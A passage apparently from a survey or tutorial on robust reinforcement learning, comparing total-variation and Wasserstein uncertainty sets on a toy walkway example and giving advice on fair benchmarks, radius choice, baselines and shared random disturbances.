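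Zhu and colleagues' survey of optimal transport in reinforcement learning concentrates on methods because performance often depends heavily on the environment, the task and the experimental settings. The choice of disturbance alone can favour one distance. A benchmark that makes a robot's leg 5% heavier favours Wasserstein distance, as with the heavier cart. One that replaces 10% of the robot's actions with random ones favours total variation, because the new environment lies within total variation 0.1 of the old one however far the random actions send the robot.

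The adversary's other restrictions can also affect the result. Abdullah and colleagues let it change only physical parameters, such as mass, within a Wasserstein limit. The resulting policy might do well because its training included heavier and lighter carts, whatever the limit. Comparing it with a policy trained on randomly chosen parameters from the same range would help to separate the two explanations. Queeney and colleagues replace recorded next states with worse ones nearby, and a useful control for their method is to move the next states by the same amount in random directions.

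### A fair comparison

A small calculation shows how much depends on the design. Return to the walkway with a drop at position 0, and let the walker choose a landing position from 1 to 10. A safe landing is worth 10, a fall is worth 0, and landing at position k costs 0.2k in effort. There are three test environments:

- Nominal: every landing is exact.
- Slips: 10% of landings are one position short.
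- Sudden falls: 10% of landings end in the drop, whatever the target.

A total-variation set with radius 0.1 subtracts 1 from every option, so the walker lands at position 1. An order-1 Wasserstein set with the same radius subtracts 1/k, so the best position is 2. Increasing the Wasserstein radius to 1 changes the subtracted amount to 10/k and the best position to 7.

| Policy | Nominal | Slips | Sudden falls | Average | Worst |
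|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, ρ = 0.1: position 1 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.13 | 8.8 |
| Wasserstein, ρ = 0.1: position 2 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.27 | 8.6 |
| Wasserstein, ρ = 1: position 7 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 8.27 | 7.6 |

With both radii at 0.1, the Wasserstein policy does better on average, but the total-variation policy has the better worst result. A benchmark with only slips would favour Wasserstein distance, and one with only sudden falls would favour total variation. Because the average depends on how many tests of each kind the designer includes, a report should give the result for every environment as well as the average and the worst.

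Changing the unit of length would change the Wasserstein policy, so comparing the policies at equal numerical radii is unsound. One alternative is to give each set the smallest radius that covers a list of known errors. If the list contains only slips, both radii are 0.1. If it also contains sudden falls, the total-variation radius stays at 0.1, but the Wasserstein radius rises to 1, as before. The Wasserstein policy then does worse than the total-variation policy in all three environments. The designer should therefore justify the list from knowledge of the system and settle on it before seeing the results.

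The other way is to match the policies' nominal performance, for example by choosing radii so that each policy loses 0.2 of reward when the model is right. Wasserstein radii between 0.04 and 0.12 do this by moving the walker to position 2. No total-variation radius does, because under total variation the walker always lands at position 1. It is therefore safer to try a range of radii for each distance and plot nominal reward against reward under each kind of error. The plot shows how much reward each distance can achieve under error for a given loss of nominal reward, and it doesn't depend on the units of the radius.

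The comparison should also include the non-robust policy. On the walkway, that policy also lands at position 1, so the total-variation set does not explain the better worst result. An ordinary policy trained with a lower discount factor is another useful baseline, because total variation often acts like a shorter planning horizon. If this policy performs as well as the total-variation policy, the designer can get the same benefit with less computation.

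The held-out environments should include errors of sizes that were not used to choose the radii. For example, a slip of two positions would make the walker at position 2 fall as well. Each method also needs several training runs, because two runs of the same algorithm can produce different policies.

Using the same random disturbances for every policy makes small differences easier to see. Under sudden falls, positions 1 and 2 differ by 0.2, while the result of a single trial has a standard deviation of 3. It takes about 1,800 independent trials per policy for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If both walkers face the same sequence of falls, the difference is exactly 0.2 in every trial.
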